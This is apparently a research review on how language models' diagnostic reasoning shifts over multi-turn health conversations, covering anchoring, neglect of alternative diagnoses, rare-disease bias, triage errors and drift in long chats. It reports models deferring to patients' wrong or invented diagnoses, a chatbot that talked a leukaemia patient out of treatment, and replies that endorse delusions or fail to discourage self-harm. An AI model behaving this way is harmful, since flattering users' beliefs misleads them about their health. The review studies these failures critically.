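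These 25 cases were unusually unstable because a case qualified only if the doctor's leading diagnosis shifted sharply at both stages. In another comparison, wrong suggestions lowered first-place accuracy only from 50% to 48%. The rise in top-five accuracy from 72% to 84% among the 25 cases amounts to three cases, which could be chance. It could also mean that suggesting another diagnosis, even a wrong one, makes the final list more varied.

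The suggestions contained no new facts about the patient, so this experiment is closer to the tests of sycophancy than to a user adding details. Liu and colleagues also recorded only the leading diagnosis after each turn and a longer list at the end, so we can't tell from their results when the right diagnosis moved down the list or whether it dropped off and came back.

### Leaving alternatives off the list

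The most widely reported evidence that models neglect alternatives comes from Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Grok 4, on 29 cases from a medical reference manual. They presented each case in stages and asked about the differential diagnosis, the tests to order, the final diagnosis and the treatment. Each model had access to the whole conversation and worked through each case three times.

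Rao and colleagues write that models' failure rates on differential diagnosis often exceeded 80%. According to the medical commentary site Peter Attia MD, the rate was above 80% for all 21 models, but below 40% for the final diagnosis. Rao and colleagues conclude that models "collapse prematurely onto single answers", while clinicians remain uncertain and refine a list of possible diagnoses.

But the questions asked for every option that applied, and they counted a model as failing unless it chose all the right options and none of the wrong ones. With partial credit, accuracy on the differential was about 75%, according to Peter Attia MD. The two figures are compatible. If a question has six options and a model judges each correctly 75% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all six right 0.75⁶ = 18% of the time and fails 82% of the time. At 92% per option, it would fail only 39%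 of the time, so strict scoring turns a 17-point difference in accuracy into a 43-point difference in failure.

Even with partial credit, accuracy in Rao and colleagues' regression was about 21 points lower on the differential than on the final diagnosis. This gap doesn't show that models settle on a single answer, because a model that adds one unlikely disease to an otherwise perfect list fails just like a model that names only one disease. It also doesn't show that explanations disappear over time, because the models gave a differential near the start of each case and a final diagnosis later, and nobody asked them to update the differential in between.

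Rao and colleagues acknowledge other limitations. They switched off web search and the optional reasoning modes, the cases are public and may have been in the models' training data, and they didn't test any clinicians for comparison. In Science Media Centre Spain's *AI models are still not reliable for unsupervised medical diagnosis* (2026), the general practitioner Susana Manso García praises the design but notes that medical students did the scoring, which adds some subjectivity, and that no real patients took part. Peter Attia MD calls the result a baseline and points to a 2026 study in *Science* in which OpenAI's older o1-preview matched or beat physicians, with its largest advantage at early triage, when information was scarcest. That study is evidence against a general inability to reason at the open-ended start of a case.

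A different test produced a similar gap. Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026), in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, gave 32 models 20 difficult blood-cancer cases. Each case had three rounds, from the first clinic visit to long-term treatment, and the models had to request test results one at a time. An AI judge, which the researchers had checked against a haematologist, scored the answers. The models averaged 66.6% for diagnosis and 43.6% for reasoning about the alternatives, which was the lowest-scoring component for every model.

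The size of this gap also depends on the scoring. Braitsch and colleagues separately graded the written reasoning of 17 models, using a rubric designed for medical trainees. The models earned 89% of the available points for the differential and 77.5% for considering alternatives. The two sets of scores aren't directly comparable, but one possible reason for the difference is that models consider alternatives in their reasoning and then leave them out of their answers, so users never see them.

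The models did eventually request less evidence. They obtained about 57% of the available results in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the third, when they requested fewer than two items on average. When a model stops ordering tests, it gets no new results that could show one of its alternative explanations is right.

Braitsch and colleagues also followed each diagnosis from the first round to the third. Of the diagnoses that were correct at first, 50.8% were wrong or only partly correct by the end. In most of these cases, the model still named the right disease but not its exact subtype, which the third round required. Of the diagnoses that started out wrong or partly correct, 34.4% became fully correct. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six of its early errors, while Qwen3 Next 80B corrected one of 14.

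More information can also improve the differential diagnosis. In *Performance of DeepSeek V3.2 and ChatGPT 5.1 in Musculoskeletal Triage*, a study of outpatients with low back pain, both models produced differentials from the main complaint alone and then again with more information, and their agreement scores rose by about one standard deviation. The models didn't always produce a differential for cases they had triaged incorrectly, so the scores may leave out some of the worst failures.

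### Two conditions at once

When a patient has more than one condition, a model that settles on a single explanation will miss something. In *CLIMB*, Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) tested this by having models interview simulated patients with up to four conditions. The model could ask up to 20 questions and chose its diagnoses from a list. The researchers told the model that the patient might have several diseases and that it shouldn't stop after finding one.

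For one experiment, Kesmen and colleagues created 195 patients who each had two equally severe conditions. Each patient saw the model twice, opening once with three findings from one condition and once with three from the other. Because each condition took both positions, a difference between them can't come from one disease being easier to recognise. GPT-5.6 identified the condition that opened the conversation 65% of the time and the other one 32% of the time. For Gemma-4, a smaller open model, the figures were 58% and 41%. The final answers broke down as follows:

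| Conditions in the final answer | GPT-5.6 | Gemma-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 17% | 24% |
| Only the one that opened the conversation | 47% | 33% |
| Only the other one | 15% | 17% |
| Neither | 21% | 26% |

Kesmen and colleagues suggest that a model could produce this pattern by treating diagnoses as mutually exclusive. If only one diagnosis can be true, the probabilities must add up to 100%, so raising one means lowering others. Suppose conditions A and B both start at 50%, and the patient reports two symptoms that are each three times as likely with A as without it. A model that treats the conditions as mutually exclusive moves A to 90% and B to 10%. If the conditions are independent, A should still rise to 90%, but B should stay at 50%. A later symptom that favours B by the same ratio should then raise B to 75%, but the model that treats the conditions as mutually exclusive raises it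 only to 25%.

One of their comparisons fits this account. They gave GPT-5.6 well-chosen findings about patients with one respiratory disease, and it named that disease 81.0% of the time. When they added a second disease to the same patients, it named the first one only 69.6% of the time. A simple statistical classifier given the same findings only fell from 92.9% to 90.5%, so most of the information was still there. But when GPT-5.6 had the complete record, the gap between its drop and the classifier's was smaller and could have been due to chance.

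Another experiment tested what happens when the two conditions share symptoms. GPT-5.6 named the second condition in 37% of cases when the opening symptoms belonged only to the first, and in 51% when both conditions shared them. It named both conditions in 27% and 32% of cases respectively, a difference too small to be reliable. Kesmen and colleagues point out that these results can't confirm the exclusivity account. A model that treats the conditions as rivals should name the second more often when the symptoms are shared, because they don't count against it, but a model that judges each condition separately should do the same, because the shared symptoms count in the second condition's favour.

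Treating explanations as mutually exclusive is often reasonable. If a headache has only one cause, evidence for a tumour is evidence against tension headache, so the worked example uses the odds between the two. But the same rule is wrong for someone who could have both. A person with a brain tumour can also have tension headaches, and tiredness can make someone with tension headaches drop a cup.

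Kesmen and colleagues also checked the list during the conversation by giving the transcript so far to a fresh copy of the model after each question and asking which diagnoses the transcript supported. In consultations with four open models where two conditions were equally severe, the condition that opened the conversation took a median of four questions to appear on the list, while the other took eleven. The other condition never appeared before the model stopped asking questions in 46% of these consultations, compared with 31% for the opening condition.

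Of the correct diagnoses that had appeared earlier, 18% were missing when the model stopped. Kesmen and colleagues don't treat this figure as evidence of forgetting, because language models give somewhat different answers each time. A diagnosis with a steady 82% chance of appearing on any list would also be missing 18% of the time.

When researchers made GPT-5.6 keep asking questions after it would have stopped, most of the diagnoses it added were wrong. After 20 questions, its list for a patient with two conditions included 1.3 of those two on average. The right explanations can therefore become harder to find as the list grows, even if none is dropped.

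*CLIMB* doesn't compare common conditions with rare ones, and the models ran with little or no reasoning. Its main finding is also evidence against drift in the headache conversation. The opening message there suggests tension headache, so a model that favours the opening condition would keep the common explanation in view and might miss a real tumour.

### What users remember

Bean, Payne and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 1,298 UK adults, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Participants imagined themselves in a scenario, and most discussed it with GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all now old models. A control group used whatever they normally would at home, usually an internet search. Everyone then chose what to do, from staying home to calling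 an ambulance, and listed the conditions that had influenced the choice. Another group of doctors had already listed the relevant conditions for each scenario.

When given the full scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. In conversations with participants, that rate fell to between 66% and 73%, often because people had left out important facts. Fewer than 34.5% of the participants' own answers included a relevant condition. In at least 31 of every 100 conversations, then, the model mentioned a relevant condition and the participant didn't list one. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with participants who used a model.

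Participants weren't good at picking out the right suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct. If everything they listed came from the model, they kept about two-thirds of the correct suggestions and just over half of the wrong ones, which is only a little better than choosing at random.

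Relevant conditions in this trial could be common or rare, so the results don't show that people forget the common explanation and remember the frightening one. Participants in every group tended to underestimate how urgently they needed care, which suggests the opposite. However, people acting out a scenario may be less afraid than people with real symptoms.

Bean and colleagues also read 30 of the conversations closely. In two of them, the model was right at first but added new, incorrect suggestions when the user supplied more details. In two others, the model focused on a single term that wasn't central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". Errors like these could lead to a rare explanation, but 30 conversations are too few to estimate how often they happen.

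When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with AI-simulated users, the results were better than those with real people and only weakly related to them. Simulated patients can't show which diagnoses a worried person will remember, though they may be adequate for testing which ones a model lists.

### Tracking the list turn by turn

None of these studies follows a full, ranked list of possible diagnoses through a conversation. *CLIMB* comes closest because it records a list after every question, but without ranking or probabilities. Feng and colleagues obtained probabilities for ten diagnoses, but they supplied the ten themselves, so none could drop off the list. MINT, the test by Fang and colleagues, recorded only a single answer and a confidence level.

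In *MTDiag*, Chouayfati, Fichtl and colleagues (2026) propose measures based on the questions a model asks, but they haven't yet tested any models with them. In their example, a patient has had a headache for three weeks because of giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can cause blindness. The model asks only about things like stress and screen time, and diagnoses tension headache. Their method would flag this as anchoring because every question concerns the same wrong diagnosis. The model sticks to the common explanation even though the rare one is correct, which shows why a test of drift must include patients who have the rare disease. But questions are only indirect evidence of which explanations a model is considering, and a model may have little reason to ask any if the user keeps volunteering details.

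To measure this directly, an experimenter could copy the conversation after each turn and prompt the model in the copy to list every explanation that is still possible, with a probability for each and one for "something else". The original conversation would continue without this prompt, so it couldn't affect later replies. The experimenter would need to repeat the prompt perhaps ten times per turn, because a single list can omit an explanation by chance. With only one list per turn, an explanation that has a steady 90% chance of appearing on each list would still be missing at least once in five turns 41% of the time.

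The experimenter would also record which explanations the model mentions in its actual reply and in what order. Systems that keep an explicit list of possible diagnoses would make this easier. At the end, real users would write down what they think is wrong and how likely they think each possibility is.

The cases would need known base rates and likelihood ratios so that every turn has a correct answer. To separate the effect of the details from that of a longer conversation, each case would also need one version with all the facts in a single message and another with the same number of turns but no new facts after the first turn.

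These records would show where the common explanation was lost. If the model's probability for tension headache falls well below the correct figure, the model has misjudged the evidence or deferred to the user. If the probability is right but the replies stop mentioning tension headache, the problem is in how the model writes its answers. If the replies do mention it, with the right emphasis, but users still leave convinced that they have a tumour, making the model's estimates more accurate won't help them.

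## Do added details push models toward rare explanations in particular?

Overweighting evidence, agreeing with the user and anchoring can each lead a model to any kind of wrong answer, including a common explanation when the true one is rare. A stronger claim is that adding details pushes models toward rare explanations in particular. If so, users with ordinary problems will hear about rare diseases more often as they add ordinary details.

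In 2009, White and Horvitz described web searches that escalated from common symptoms to serious diseases, a habit now known as consulting "Dr. Google". Hansen and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Gender Associations in LLM-Mediated ADHD Self-Diagnosis*, cite this as an earlier form of self-diagnosis and warn that a chatbot's replies may reinforce what a user already believes. People searching the web choose which results to open, so their own fear could cause the escalation, whereas a chatbot ranks the explanations itself, and its ranking could lean toward rare ones even if the user isn't afraid.

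### The appeal of a specific story

Some reasons to expect added details to favour rare explanations are arithmetic. A rare hypothesis starts far below 50%, so a reasoner who overreacts equally to evidence for and against it will raise its probability on average. A specific disease also tends to fit a long list of details better than a general complaint does. In the worked example, the five details alone favour the tumour by 243 to 1, and each further detail of the same strength triples that ratio. Only the base rate counts against the tumour, and the calculation includes it just once, however many symptoms the user adds.

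There are also many rare diseases to choose from. Eiz AlDin, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *MIMIC-RD* that a single symptom or sign can be associated with more than 1,000 rare diseases. If each of 1,000 diseases had a 1% chance of matching a user's list by coincidence, about ten would match. A model that looks for the best fit will therefore nearly always find a rare disease that fits well.

Psychologists have a test for whether added detail makes a statement seem likelier. Participants read about Linda, who cares about social justice, and judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Many choose the second, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. In general,

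P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

and this can never exceed P(A). Choosing the more detailed statement is called the *conjunction fallacy*.

In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (October 2026), Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues reported such a test on Jev, a model that returns quick choices and probabilities instead of text. On the classic item, Jev chose the correct statement in all 500 responses. On an edited version with the same logic, it chose the wrong statement in all 500 and gave the correct one a probability below 3%.

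Asking one question 500 times gives a precise result about that question only, so Imperatrice and colleagues wrote 30 more. Jev chose the more detailed statement in 54% of 15,000 responses. Chance would give 50%, so this average is weak evidence of a general preference for detail. Results varied widely between items, with Jev getting eleven right every time and nine wrong every time. It also did worse when the detailed statement came first (40% correct, against 52% when it came second).

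The perfect score on the classic item may partly reflect familiarity. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) edited 97 well-known puzzles to make them trivially easy. In one puzzle, chameleons come in three colours, and when two of different colours meet, both turn into the third. The solver must work out whether they can all end up the same colour. They can't if the groups number 13, 15 and 17, but they can with 15, 15 and 17, because the two equal groups can pair off. Models did well on the hard originals but often failed the easy versions, sometimes by reusing the original solution. They did better when the same easy problem was about football fans instead of chameleons. A correct answer to the Linda problem is therefore poor evidence that a model will follow the conjunction rule in a conversation about headaches.

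Even a clear preference for detailed stories wouldn't necessarily favour rare diseases. The ordinary explanation in the headache conversation is a conjunction: the user has tension headaches, happens to have an aunt who had a tumour, and had a clumsy moment. A model drawn to detail might prefer that explanation. A tumour seems to explain everything with a single cause, so a model drawn to single causes would prefer it.

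### What models read

Medical writing gives a distorted picture of how common diseases are. Doctors mostly publish case reports about patients who are unusual in some way, and seldom about common complaints such as tension headaches. One collection, described in *Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis* (2026), contains 36,131 case-report articles on 1,727 rare diseases, or about 21 per disease.

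Suppose tension headaches outnumber brain tumours by 1,000 to 1 among users but only by 100 to 1 in the text a model learned from. A model that took its base rate from the text would put the probability of a tumour in the worked example at 71% instead of 20%.

The collection shows that there is a large literature on rare disease, but not that models make this mistake. A model can also learn from explicit statements in text that some diseases are rare. Most rare diseases appear in text less often than common ones, so a model has less chance to learn about them. *MoBayes* (2026) gives this as a reason why GPT-5.4 did much worse on rare diseases than on common ones. A single model might both overrate a rare disease that people write about constantly, such as a brain tumour, and never suggest an obscure one.

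Training on exam cases could teach models a similar lesson, since the odd details in those cases are usually clues. In the experiment by Vishwanath and colleagues, GPT-4o treated a patient's joke as a hint. That fits this idea but can't show that training on exam cases caused the habit. Researchers could test this by training one copy of a model on exam cases and another on the same cases with the kind of stray remarks real patients make added, then comparing how much an irrelevant detail changes each copy's answers.

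### Patients who say their case is rare

In *The Patient Is Always Right?*, Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026) describe an elderly man with leukaemia whose chatbot convinced him that he had a rare complication and that the treatment his doctor recommended would make it worse. He did not have the complication, but he refused the treatment until it was too late.

In one experiment, nine models received full descriptions of 1,391 cases and ranked five possible diagnoses for each. A simulated patient then insisted on a particular diagnosis for three turns without adding any medical facts. On average, the models moved the patient's wrong diagnosis to first place in 23.2% of conversations.

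When the simulated patient claimed to have a rare case and a long history of dismissal by doctors, the models adopted the diagnosis 43.0% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 gave in least often (9.3%) and Llama 3.1 8B most often (71.1%). The averages were lower, between 12.6% and 21.9%, when the patient instead cited online research, tried to avoid a frightening diagnosis or quoted another chatbot.

A patient who says "my case is rare" has already answered the best objection to an unlikely diagnosis, which may be why the claim worked so well. But the diseases these patients named weren't necessarily rare, so the result shows that a claim of rarity sways models without showing that they favor rare diseases. The patient's history of being dismissed could also have had an effect, perhaps by prompting a more sympathetic response or by serving as weak evidence that the common explanations had already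 failed.

Some of the simulated patients insisted on a disease that Manoranjan and colleagues had made up, such as "Avernex syndrome". An invented disease has a base rate of zero, so it is the extreme case of a rare explanation. Gemma 3 27B ranked the invented disease first in 50.0% of these conversations, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Luna and none for Claude Sonnet 5. Four of the seven open models accepted invented diseases more often than real ones unrelated to the case. One possible reason is that an invented disease, unlike a real one, has no known symptoms that could conflict with the patient's. The same could apply, less strongly, to real diseases so obscure that a model knows little about them.

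### Rare diseases that models miss

Models often fail to find rare diseases, which one might not expect if they leaned strongly toward rare explanations. Eiz AlDin and colleagues gave five open models the symptoms and signs of 145 hospital patients, about 128 per patient on average. The patients had 192 rare diseases between them. The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, included 40.1% of the diseases among its ten suggestions, and the weakest, Mixtral, included 23%.

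These failures are weak evidence of a preference for common diseases, though, because the prompt asked only for rare ones. A model that followed the instruction and still missed the right disease must have suggested other rare diseases, which would not help a user either.

Another test compared rare diseases with even rarer ones. In *One Score, Two Decisions*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave models the findings of 2,000 patients, mostly with genetic diseases, and checked whether the first diagnosis was correct. They counted a disease as ultra-rare if it affects fewer than 1 person in 100,000. The last row of the table is a simple program that compares a patient's findings with stored profiles of more than 8,000 diseases:

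| System | Correct on less rare diseases | Correct on ultra-rare diseases |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 40.1% | 1.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.2% | 4.6% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B (medical model) | 46.9% | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, without reasoning | 48.2% | 18.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with reasoning | 49.5% | 22.4% |
| Profile-matching program | 31.4% | 25.6% |

The small models' accuracy nearly vanished on the rarest diseases. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost less, although its score with reasoning is slightly flattering because it failed to answer some of the harder cases. The matching program lost least, which suggests that the findings often contained enough information to identify the disease. (Its true score could be as low as 5.2%, because some of its profiles drew on the same sources as the patients' records.)

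Jiang and colleagues grouped diseases by how many people have them, while earlier research on what models fail to learn had usually grouped facts by how often they appear in text. When they compared pairs of diseases that appear about equally often in text, most of the gap remained, but they had too few pairs to rule out that the gap exists because models' training text contains less about the rarest diseases.

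Lower accuracy on rarer diseases doesn't prove that a model underrates them. Suppose two diseases cause identical symptoms and one is ten times as common. The most accurate strategy overall is to always name the common one, even though that is wrong for every patient who has the other. A steep drop in accuracy on rare diseases can therefore come from good reasoning, poor knowledge or a bias toward common diseases. To detect a bias toward rare diseases, researchers would have to count how often models name a rare disease when the patient has a common one, but neither of these tests included patients with common diseases.

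Telling a model to think of rare diseases doesn't necessarily help it find the right one. In *Rare Disease Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models at Scale*, Schumacher, Naik and Kannan (2025) had GPT-4o read simulated conversations between a doctor and a patient with one of 575 rare diseases. Its five suggestions included the right disease 56.8% of the time. This fell to 52.7% when GPT-4o first listed rare candidates and then considered that list, so it could evidently suggest more rare diseases without making better suggestions. When the list came from a smaller model trained on rare diseases, the figure rose to 74.4%.

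### A common disease and a rare one, in stages

The most relevant evidence against a general pull toward rarity comes from a study that included both kinds of patient and gave the information in steps. Wang, Yang and Guo (2026), in *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models*, used 28 published cases of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a common lung disease, and 28 of relapsing polychondritis, a rare disease in which the immune system attacks cartilage. Four Chinese models first read the patient's history and listed possible diagnoses. They then received the results of the physical examination and tests, and gave a final diagnosis. The table shows how many of the 28 cases each model got right:

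| Model | Lung disease, ranked first after history | Lung disease, final answer | Cartilage disease, ranked first after history | Cartilage disease, final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 25 | 26 | 9 | 20 |
| Kimi K1.5 | 25 | 26 | 3 | 7 |
| Doubao 1.5 | 23 | 25 | 10 | 22 |
| Leftdoctor GPT 3.5 | 25 | 23 | 2 | 8 |

Across the four models, the extra information raised accuracy on the rare disease from 21% to 51%. Accuracy on the common disease also rose, from 87.5% to 89%, when it should have fallen if extra information by itself pushed models toward rare explanations. Only Leftdoctor did worse on the common disease, by two cases.

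So additional findings moved these models toward a rare disease mainly when the patient had one. But unlike a worried user's mention of a dropped cup, these findings were results that doctors had chosen to collect, and in the lung cases they presumably pointed to lung disease. The study also recorded only which diagnosis came first, not the probability the models gave each one, so a rare disease could have risen from 1% to 30% in a lung patient's case without affecting the score. And because Wang and colleagues tested only one rare disease and one common one, they can't separate the effect of rarity from that of difficulty. The cartilage disease is also harder to recognise because it affects several organs.

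They also classified the models' mistakes, finding 61 errors in the 55 wrong final answers about the cartilage disease. In nine of these errors, the model favoured a common disease even though it had identified clues to the rare one, which is the opposite of drift. The most common error, with 21 instances, was ignoring negative findings, such as a test result that should have ruled out a disease. This error could favour either common or rare diseases. In the headache conversation, a model that ignored a normal neurological examination would leave the tumour too high on its list.

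### Urgency ratings from ChatGPT Health

A widely reported test of ChatGPT Health, the health service OpenAI launched in January 2026, found that it rated some cases as too urgent and others as not urgent enough. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added measurements such as laboratory results. They presented each version in 16 variants, for a total of 960 responses. In each response, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from staying at home to going to the emergency department immediately.

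ChatGPT Health rated 52% of emergencies too low, but that figure comes from 64 responses about two conditions. A worsening asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 errors, and a dangerous complication of diabetes for the other five. Ramaswamy and colleagues later added four classic emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, and ChatGPT Health rated all 128 of those responses correctly. The error rate across all six conditions is 17%. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes one asthma response in which ChatGPT Health mentioned early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but still advised waiting.

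ChatGPT Health unnecessarily recommended seeing a doctor in 65% of its responses about harmless conditions, such as a viral sore throat. The scale explains part of this pattern, since an emergency can't be rated too high or a harmless condition too low. For harmless conditions, added information made the answers less alarming. ChatGPT Health rated these conditions too high in 95% of responses when it was given only symptoms and history, and in 34% when it was also given measurements. Measurements from someone with a harmless condition would mostly be reassuring.

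In half of the variants, the user's message included a remark playing down the symptoms, of the kind a relative might make. In borderline scenarios, where doctors considered two neighbouring levels acceptable, advice shifted in 13.3% of responses with the remark (32 of 240) and 3.3% without it (8 of 240). The shift was toward less urgent care, according to epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high-risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026). The published odds ratio of 11.7 comes from a statistical model that compares responses within the same scenario; dividing the odds directly gives only about 4.5. In scenarios that clearly needed urgent care, the remark had no reliable effect. A user's comment can pull an answer toward the mild explanation as well as the frightening one.

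Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, criticize the test's format because the prompt required a single letter, ruled out clarifying questions and told the model to use only the information in the message. They gave five models an asthma emergency 25 times each, with and without the forced letter. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 16% of the forced choices and in every free-text answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended it in none of the forced choices and in every free-text answer, while both Claude models were right every time in both formats.

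Across all 17 of Fraile Navarro and colleagues' scenarios, natural messages raised accuracy only from 63.6% to 70.1%. The researchers had no access to ChatGPT Health itself, and they used AI models to write the scenarios and judge the free-text answers. When they removed the restrictions from the original test's exact prompts, some models improved and others got worse. Their results make the 52% figure an unreliable estimate for everyday use, but don't establish the right one. OpenAI also told Pulse, a news site for doctors, that the test didn't reflect how people typically use the service.

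In the peer-review file for Ramaswamy and colleagues' study, one referee doubted that 960 responses amounted to 960 separate tests, since most of the variations hardly affected the answers. A more basic limitation here is that urgency is different from rarity. An asthma attack is common and can be an emergency, while many rare diseases develop slowly. A model's advice to see a doctor about a sore throat may reflect caution rather than a judgment that the illness is unusual.

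### A direct measurement

No study appears to have tracked how common a model's leading explanation is from one turn to the next. *MeDxAgent* (2026) reports accuracy in simulated consultations by how common the disease is, but only for the final diagnosis. Kesmen and colleagues followed the list of diagnoses during a consultation, but compared diseases by the order in which they came up and by severity, not by how common they were. When patients had two equally severe conditions, the one that opened the conversation increased its lead from 8 to 16 percentage points because the models kept asking about it. This favours whatever the user mentions first, which for most people is probably something common.

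The indirect evidence therefore supports the claim that details push models toward explanations that match them, whether rare or common, rather than toward rare ones in general. The lung patients' extra findings didn't lead the models away from a common disease, and a reassuring remark made ChatGPT Health's answers less alarming. Models are probably most likely to drift toward a rare disease when it is well known, its symptoms are vague enough to match ordinary complaints, and the user selects details with it in mind. A brain tumour meets all three conditions in the headache conversation. Models are more likely to miss an obscure genetic disease, which usually doesn't meet them all.

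Researchers could use the martingale property to test directly whether models favour rare explanations too much. If 0.1% of the people who ask a chatbot about headaches have a brain tumour, a Bayesian would consider a tumour more likely than not in at most 2 of every 1,000 conversations. A model that did so in 20 of every 1,000 would be doing it at least ten times too often.

The sample would have to be large and consist of ordinary users, most of whom don't have a rare condition. Test sets built from published case reports leave those people out.

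## Does the drift keep growing in long conversations?

The headache conversation lasted four turns, and few of the experiments so far have gone much beyond ten. Some people talk to a chatbot for hundreds of turns and come to believe that they have made a breakthrough in physics or that the chatbot is conscious. These beliefs resemble a rare diagnosis in that their base rate is very low and people often reach them in small steps.

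In a long conversation, both the model's answers and the user's beliefs can drift. Conditional drift refers to the change in the model's answers, but the user's beliefs also matter because they affect what the user says next. Either can drift without the other. For example, a frightened user may become more convinced that they have a tumour even if the model gives the same sensible estimate every time. Not every change in a user's belief is drift. *BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) distinguishes users who change their minds because of new evidence from those who do so because the model keeps nudging them.

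### Opinions before and after ten rounds

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models a question, gave them a task that added text to the conversation, and asked the question again. In some tests, the task was an argument of up to ten rounds with another model about a moral dilemma or a possibly unsafe request. Either the two models debated or one tried to persuade the other. In other tests, which asked about issues such as gun control, the model read up to 80,000 words of political writing or did its own web research.

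To measure stated belief, Geng and colleagues had the model choose between a supporting and an opposing statement. To measure behaviour, they gave it a task in which each possible action implied a view, as choosing a vegan restaurant might imply support for veganism. The table shows how often each measure changed:

| Model | Belief, after persuasion | Behaviour, after persuasion | Belief, after reading | Behaviour, after reading |
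|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 72.7% | 43.3% | 13.5% | 10.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 37.8% | 25.0% | 12.2% | 9.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 27.2% | 37.8% | 18.4% | 17.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 19.4% | 6.7% | 15.6% |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0% | 25.6% |

Debate changed GPT-5's stated belief less often than persuasion did (54.7%). Web research changed the fewest stated beliefs, ranging from 1.7% for GPT-5 to 10.8% for Grok 4.

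These changes aren't necessarily errors, since a moral dilemma has no agreed answer and the other model may have made a good argument. A model with only a slight preference for one answer may also switch by chance when asked again. The 1.7% figure suggests this was rare for GPT-5's political answers, but its answers to the dilemmas may have been less stable.

Geng and colleagues also varied the length of the persuasion from two to ten rounds for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Stated beliefs changed mostly in the early rounds and then levelled off, but behaviour kept changing, so asking the models only for their opinions would have missed the later drift. In the reading experiments, two conservative books changed more answers the more of them a model read, while two progressive books had most of their effect early. Four books are too few to tell whether their politics caused this difference.

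### Divergence that levels off

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift reaches a stable level. They compared each tested model with a reference model, GPT-4.1, which received the same conversation and a statement of the user's original goal. At every turn, both models assign a probability to each possible next piece of text. The difference between the two sets of probabilities is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*:

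divergence = sum of q × log(q / p) over all possible next pieces of text

Here q is the tested model's probability and p is the reference model's. Suppose the only possible next words are "tension" and "tumour". If the reference model gives them 80% and 20%, and the tested model gives them 10% and 90%, the divergence is 0.1 × log(0.1/0.8) + 0.9 × log(0.9/0.2), or about 1.15. If the models agree exactly, the divergence is zero.

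Dongre and colleagues tested three open models from 2024. In one task, the models played customers with a fixed goal, such as exchanging a keyboard. Their divergence averaged between 5.8 and 6.9 and changed little from early to late turns. In another task, the models had to keep rewriting a passage as three formal bullet points while the user asked for an increasingly casual style. Over eight turns, each model's divergence again fluctuated around its own level.

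Dongre and colleagues also report a "restoring force", because a high divergence at one turn tended to fall at the next. For the two Llama models in the rewriting task, each extra point of divergence predicted a fall of 1.0 to 1.4 points. But random readings around a fixed average would behave similarly, since an unusually high reading is usually followed by a lower one. The result supports a stable level of divergence over eight turns, but it doesn't show that anything would bring a model back after a real push away from that level.

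The answers can also be wrong while the divergence is stable. If the tested model in the example puts a tumour at 90% on every turn while the reference model stays at 20%, the divergence stays at 1.15 and the answer stays wrong. If both models rise to 99% together, the divergence drops to zero even though both have drifted. Two models that give the same diagnosis in different words will also diverge. Dongre and colleagues acknowledge that their measure isn't "an absolute measure of semantic correctness". They also had another AI model rate how well the simulated customers kept to their goals and profiles, and the averages were only 2.7 to 2.9 out of 5. Two reminders of the goal raised these averages to between 3.3 and 3.4.

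The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. In the experiments by Geng and colleagues, the stated beliefs also levelled off, but only after many had changed, so drift can be large even if it stops growing.

### Hundreds of messages

Newer tests cover conversations much longer than ten rounds. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) used real conversations from 18 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. Newer models read a conversation up to one of the user's messages and wrote the next reply. An AI judge checked the reply for behaviours such as endorsing a delusion or claiming to be conscious.

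The main test used excerpts of up to 20 messages. Adding earlier messages from the same conversation raised GPT-5.4's rate of delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points per 100 messages. This estimate adjusts for how often the earlier replies had already shown it. When a user had expressed suicidal thoughts, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm also rose, from 30.0% to 41.1% with 350 added messages. Sycophancy didn't clearly increase with conversation length.

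GPT-5.4 showed delusional behaviour in 15.6% of its replies in the main test, compared with 86.2% of the original replies. That comparison overstates the improvement, because the researchers had picked excerpts in which the original chatbot behaved badly. When GPT-4o, which wrote most of the original replies, answered the same messages again, its rate was 50.3%, so the gap between 50.3% and 15.6% is a fairer measure.

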